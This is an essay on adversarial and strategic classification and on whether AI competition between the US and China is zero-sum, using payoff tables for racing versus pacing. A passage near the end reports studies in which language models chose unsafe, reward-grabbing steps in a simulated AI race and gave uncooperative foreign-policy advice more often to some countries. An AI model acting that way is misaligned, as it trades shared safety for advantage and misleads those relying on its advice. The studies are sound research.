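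One of their examples is a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success. Suppose the school should admit children from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.04. Families will buy up to 49 books, so a cutoff of 101 would admit children whose homes started with 52. A cutoff of 150 selects exactly the right children, but a family with 101 books must now buy 49 more to get its child admitted, even though the child already qualified.

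The design problem is easy here because the cost depends only on the difference between two totals. For such costs, which Hardt and colleagues call separable, the Jury only has to choose one cutoff, and it can learn a good one efficiently from examples. For general costs, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard.

If some families can buy books at half price, no single cutoff is right for everyone. Those families will buy up to 99 books, so a cutoff of 150 admits those who started with as few as 51. Raising the cutoff to 200 prevents this but excludes full-price families who started with 101 to 150 books. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) studies such unequal costs in college admissions.

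### What real attackers do

A worst-case model can also be too optimistic, because the attacker may have moves that the defender never considered. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes too small for a person to notice, and found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers won't mind. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Training against tiny pixel changes doesn't protect against either attack.

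In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched a database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradient-based attacks. They also examined phishing pages for which a commercial detector had given uncertain results. Most were unlike the training data, and the ones they studied closely used decades-old tricks. This sample would not have included an attack that fooled the detector completely, and they acknowledge that they can't prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion, where attackers rarely have access to the model's gradients.

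This research often measures cost poorly. Of 88 papers on attacking machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. Many papers count queries to the system instead. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first.

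Attackers are also selective about software flaws. Heaton (2026), in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, found evidence of exploitation for only 626 (1.2%) of 54,012 flaws with a critical severity score. Yet 188 of the 1,733 flaws known to have been used in attacks scored below 7, a common cutoff for repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports a similar share for flaws found by AI. Attackers can often still use old flaws. Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, reports Verizon's finding that about three quarters of the flaws it detected from a US government list of exploited flaws had not been fully fixed.

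The small percentages don't show that the other flaws are safe to ignore. Some exploitation goes unnoticed, and attackers choose after defenders do. A defender who always closed route A would never see an attack on it, so would never learn whether one would be profitable. The number of recorded flaws can also rise for reasons unrelated to attackers. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counts 57,883 new flaws and 674 newly listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026, but warns against dividing one by the other, partly because more organizations can now register flaws.

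### When attacks get cheaper

Recent attacks have been fast, which suggests that they take little effort once a flaw is public. According to the security company Rapid7, 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy medical-records servers that attackers targeted within a day of new flaws receiving their official numbers. In 23 days, the servers recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses. Speed is only indirect evidence of how much effort an attack takes, though. In July 2026, a researcher quoted by Poireault thought that AI was still helping people find flaws more than exploit them, but newer models may already have changed that.

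If both attack costs in the first example halve, route A costs the attacker 15 and makes a profit of 5. A defender who closed B now loses 100, while one who closed A still loses 40. The other models change too:

| Model | Effect of halving the attacker's costs |
|---|---|
| Worst case | The guarantee is the same, but more people may attack |
| Spam with a price per added word | Up to about 40 added words are worthwhile instead of 20 |
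| Search by test messages | The best disguise is the same, but more spammers can afford to look for it |
| Prediction game | The filter may have to double ρ₁ to be sure of a single equilibrium |
| School admissions | The cutoff has to rise from 150 books to 200 |

If books were free, every family could meet any cutoff, and the school could learn nothing from the number of books. If attacks were free, a profit-seeking attacker would still prefer B to A, the most damaging route, because B brings in more. But the attacker would also use A whenever it was open, so the worst-case plan becomes a better choice as the cost of attacking falls.

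### Choosing a model

A cost-based model has to cover the most motivated attacker, not just a typical one. Suppose 1,000 people might attack, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of valuing route A at more than 30. The chance that at least one of them does is 63%, and closing B is the better choice only if that chance is below 40%.

The choice of model also depends on whether the defender can recover from a mistake. A spam filter's operator can see what gets through and update the filter the next day, so a rough estimate of spammers' costs is good enough to start with. If one successful attack would be a disaster, or the defence is hard to change later, worst-case planning is safer. When many of the people being classified are honest, the designer should use strategic classification and account for the burden that qualifying places on them.

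A defender who knows the attacker's costs but not their gains can assume a limit on the attacker's budget instead. If nobody can spend more than 20, nobody can use route A, so closing B prevents every attack, whatever the attackers would gain. The defender only needs to be sure that every attacker's budget is below 30, the cost of route A.

*Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) limits what the attacker might want. Its method trains a classifier against the most harmful attacker in a chosen set, where each attacker makes the change that best serves their own aims. If the set covers every possible aim, this is ordinary worst-case training. A smaller set might contain only attackers who want to make a product look more expensive.

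Excessive caution reduced accuracy in experiments on CIFAR-10. A network trained against worst-case attacks classified 45.5% of images correctly under such an attack and an average of 69.9% when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label for each class. With no attack, it classified 79.8% correctly, compared with 93.1% for an ordinary network. Training against a suitable smaller set of attackers generally recovered some of that lost accuracy and gave better protection against the attackers in the set, but the guarantee no longer applies if the real attacker is outside it.

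A defender can also assign probabilities to the attacker's possible gains, as *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same main title as Dalvi's, does. Suppose the gain from route A is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 35. It exceeds 30 with probability 20%, so closing B is better because it loses 20 on average, while closing A loses 40. A defender who prepares for the worst possible gain would close A, because closing B could lose 100.

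## Judging whether competition over AI is zero-sum

Like the operator of a spam filter, governments and AI companies have to guess their rivals' payoffs. Politicians often describe AI development as a race between the United States and China. In a zero-sum race, the two countries would have nothing to agree on, but a deal could help both if they also face shared dangers. People often see zero-sum conflicts where there are none, so calling something a race is weak evidence that it is zero-sum.

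### Grades that nobody competes for

*Zero-sum bias* (Meegan, 2010) studied students at a Canadian university that forbids instructors to limit the number of high grades. Meegan showed 556 students the grades of the first 19 of 20 presenters in a course and asked them to predict the last presenter's grade. Half saw mostly high grades, and the rest saw grades spread evenly around the middle. Mostly high grades suggest a generous marker, so the last presenter should do well too. Yet the reported test statistics imply that 66 of the 278 students who saw mostly high grades predicted a D or an F, compared with 12 of the 278 in the other group.

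The bias ran in only one direction, since students in a second experiment (308 participants) who saw mostly low grades did not expect a high one to follow. In a third experiment, with 368 students, half first read a reminder that grades are not a competition. Of the 184 who read it, 14 predicted a D or an F, compared with 41 of the 184 who did not. Meegan grants that very high grades are rare in practice, which could justify some pessimism. But the effect of the reminder suggests that many students had been treating good grades as if they were in limited supply.

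### Trades that help both sides

Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, asked people to rate how much better or worse off each side was after 12 everyday exchanges, such as paying $30 for a shirt or swapping soy sauce for vinegar. Of the 86 people in the analysis, 88% thought at least one exchange brought no overall gain. On average, participants judged that buyers lost in 2.54 of eight purchases and sellers in only 0.49.

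The supplement to *Win–Win Denial* (2021), a later paper by the same researchers, gives the results for each exchange. Only 52% of participants thought both sides gained when Sam paid $33,000 for a Toyota, and 40% thought the dealer gained while Sam lost. When two colleagues swapped hamburgers from different chains, only 29% thought both gained. Asking whether people "benefited" instead of whether they were "better off" made the answers more positive, but participants were still more likely to say that buyers lost than that sellers did.

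One could object that most participants saw most purchases as good for both sides. The researchers reply, in a passage quoted on Econlib, that in economic theory nearly all voluntary trades should look that way. This standard may be too strict, since buyers make mistakes and often know less than sellers. Their second study gives stronger evidence. When the description added a reason such as "because she wanted the shirt", the share of people who saw at least one exchange as having no overall gain fell to 39%. The added words contain almost no information, so many people had apparently not considered why anyone would make the trade.

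### When zero-sum beliefs are right

For *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023. They asked how much people agreed that one group's gains come at another's expense in four settings: ethnic groups, citizens and non-citizens, income classes, and countries that trade with each other. Correlations between answers in the four settings ranged from 0.29 to 0.57, which suggests that people have a general outlook as well as opinions on each topic.

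People with a more zero-sum outlook were more likely to support redistribution, affirmative action, and stricter limits on immigration. Democrats scored somewhat higher than Republicans on average, but the two parties overlapped heavily, so someone's view of competition with China can't be inferred from their party.

Zero-sum thinking also varied with experience. It was weaker among people whose families had risen economically and, in data from 72 countries, among those who grew up during faster economic growth. It was strongest among Black respondents, especially those with enslaved ancestors. Slavery enriched owners at the expense of the people they enslaved, so a family that drew a zero-sum lesson from it was not mistaken.

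Zero-sum beliefs are accurate when the total is fixed, as when two farmers want the same field. Meegan worried that publicity about zero-sum bias could lead people to dismiss such beliefs even when they are correct. He argued that people should judge a proposed trade deal by whether it is likely to help both sides. The same test applies to competition over AI. Two countries cannot both have the most capable model, so rank is zero-sum, but both can benefit from a new medicine or a method for controlling AI.

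### Do language models have the same bias?

Governments may ask language models for advice on these questions, so it would be useful to know whether models share the bias. A direct test would give models Meegan's questions about grades or Johnson's questions about purchases, but the closest studies measure how models behave in games and crises.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models on 38 standard games and found that they behaved more alike when competing than when they could cooperate. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), every model recommended the cooperative option more than 75% of the time in scenarios about cooperation between countries. The models gave uncooperative advice more often to Russia, China and India than to the United States and Britain, which could be a problem for an adviser.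 A model could also recommend cooperation without understanding who gains from it.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had models play companies in an AI race. In each round, a company takes a safe step of length 1 or an unsafe step of length 1.5, which also earns more immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds, and the company in front at the end wins 100. The winner then loses everything with a probability that grows with its share of unsafe steps, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

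Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the maximum is 60%. Under the game's rules, two companies that always play safe expect 59 each, and two that always play unsafe expect 27 each, so the game is not zero-sum. But a company that takes one unsafe step against a rival that takes none expects about 103.

The share of unsafe steps in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 56% for people. These figures don't show whether the models thought the game was zero-sum, or whether they understood it. When Pham and colleagues questioned a small model about the rules, it recalled them correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Instructions also affected how the models played. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest instruction than with the most cautious.

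### A race for a prize of 10

In that game, only the winner can suffer a setback. The AI policy debate is largely about disasters that would hurt everyone, and a smaller game can include such disasters.

Two states compete for a prize worth 10, and each can race or go slowly. If both do the same, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins. The probability of disaster is 20% if both race, 10% if only one does, and zero if neither does. In a disaster, the prize is destroyed and each state loses a further L.

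With L = 10, a state that races alone expects a payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and its rival expects −1. If both race, each expects 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. The table gives the first state's payoff, then the second's. In the last column, each state cares only about its lead, meaning its own payoff minus its rival's.

| Choices | L = 10 | L = 50 | Lead only, any L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
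| First races, second paces | 8, −1 | 4, −5 | 9, −9 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | −6, −6 | 0, 0 |

With L = 10, racing is each state's best choice whatever the other does. It yields 8 instead of 5 if the other state paces, and 2 instead of −1 if the other races. Yet when both race, each gets 2 instead of the 5 it would get if both paced, as in the prisoner's dilemma. With L = 50, pacing is best whatever the other does. The best choice changes at L = 40. Whether L is above or below 40, both states prefer pacing together to racing together, so the game is not strictly competitive.

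If the states care only about their lead, the game becomes zero-sum and racing is always the better choice. L cancels out of the payoffs because a disaster hurts both states equally. Each state would therefore race even if the disaster would destroy them both.

### How much does the rival's loss count?

Few leaders would say that they care only about the lead, but a smaller concern with it can be enough. Suppose a state counts each point its rival loses as k points for itself. In this game it should race if k is above (L − 40)/(L + 50), provided L is at least 40:

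| Cost of disaster, L | Racing is best if k is above |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

With L = 50, a state that values its rival's loss at just over a tenth of its own gain will race. If both states value losses this way, each ends up with −6 instead of 5.

People sometimes accept a smaller gain to stay ahead. Meegan describes a 1978 experiment by Marilynn Brewer and Madelyn Silver in which participants divided money between a member of their own group and a member of another. They tended to maximize their own member's lead over the other, even when this gave their own member less money.

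It can be rational for a state to care about relative gains, because its rival could later use greater wealth or power against it. That later harm belongs in the state's own payoffs. Subtracting the rival's whole payoff is a poor substitute, because it counts patients cured in the rival state as a loss and treats a disaster that harms both states equally as neutral.

*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* distinguishes this preference from another form of zero-sum thinking, choosing the strategy with the best worst case. With L = 50, a state that cares only about its lead should race, but a state that fears the worst from its rival should pace, because its worst outcome is −5 if it paces and −6 if it races. Distrust of a rival therefore isn't enough to justify a race. The paper also shows that in some games, two players who plan for the worst do better than two who play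 an equilibrium.

### Is disaster worse than defeat?

The best argument for treating AI as nearly strictly competitive is that the winner might gain lasting control over the loser. Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing is worth −100, while L is still 10. A state that races alone then expects 89, and its rival expects −91. If both race, each expects −2, compared with 0 if both pace. The shared interest in avoiding disaster is worth only 2 to each of them, so racing is clearly the better choice, and it stays so until L reaches 900, nine times the harm from losing.

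This argument depends on a lead being decisive and on disaster being fairly unlikely. If the risk were 30% with one racer and 60% with two, pacing would be best once L passed about 233. Even when racing is each side's best choice, a deal that both sides could enforce would help both, and with L = 100 it would be worth 20 to each.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a similar trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. A team's *enmity* measures how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be. At maximum enmity, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. More enmity and more teams can raise the risk of disaster. More information about the teams' abilities can too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take chances.

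For those who stress shared catastrophe, the practical question is how to enforce a deal. In the game with L = 10, a state gains 3 by racing, whatever its rival does. A penalty of more than 3 for racing would make pacing the best choice, but only if the other side could detect the race. Without detection, a state that keeps its promise risks getting −1, even though both states have an interest in the deal.

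### How talk of a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it can discourage cooperation and encourage haste. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence and that the claim could become self-fulfilling.

In the games so far, talk could not have this effect by changing a state's beliefs about its rival, because the state's best choice was the same whatever the rival did. Beliefs can matter if the first racer creates most of the danger. Suppose the risk is 15% with one racer and 20% with two, and L is 30.

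| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 5 | −4.5 |
| Race | 4 | −2 |

Now each state wants to do what the other does. Racing is a state's best choice if it puts the probability that its rival is racing above 2/7, or about 29%. If a false report raised both states' estimates from 20% to 40%, both would race, and each would end up 7 points worse off.

People do seem to react to their rivals in this way. In the human data that Pham and colleagues examined, the opponent's previous move was the best predictor of whether someone would take an unsafe step. This is only an association in a laboratory game, and it doesn't show that speeches influence governments. The warning is also limited, because if the rival really is racing, keeping quiet about it won't help, and pacing alone would be a mistake in this game. Public claims about a rival's plans therefore need good evidence.

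### What governments and companies have done

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and compared competition over AI to the space race. The plan also called for research on making AI easier to understand and control. The title fits the strictly competitive view, but that research would also be valuable if the main danger were one the competitors shared.

Chip controls are harder to classify. In November 2026, a new US rule began to require licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Someone who thinks the contest is strictly competitive will favour such controls because they slow China down. Someone who fears a shared disaster could favour them too, because a state with a secure lead gives up less by being cautious. In the game with L = 10, a state that is sure to win gets 10 by pacing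 and 8 by racing. But this second argument works only if the leader does slow down. If it doesn't, the controls may convince China that the United States is racing, which can give China a reason to race.

The September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington is evidence against a purely zero-sum contest. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. But this evidence is weak, because the governments give up little by setting up a channel, and neither has to slow down. The summit produced no major breakthroughs. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control. Analysts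 in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw both a shared risk and continuing competition.

Such a channel could have mixed effects. Suppose it halves the risk of disaster in the original game, to 10% with two racers and 5% with one. With L = 10, both states still race, but each now expects 3.5 instead of 2. With L = 50, the lower risk makes racing the best choice, and each state's expected payoff falls from 5 to −0.5. A measure that makes racing safer can leave both sides worse off if it leads them to race, so it works best combined with a limit on the race itself.

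AI companies began publicly discussing such limits in late 2026. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate. He also argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

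This looks more like a disagreement about enforcement than a zero-sum conflict. If one company can secretly exceed the limit, a company that keeps to it is in the position of the state that gets −1. But proposals are easy to make, even for a company that expects to keep racing. Stronger evidence would be a company delaying a model only because of an agreed limit.
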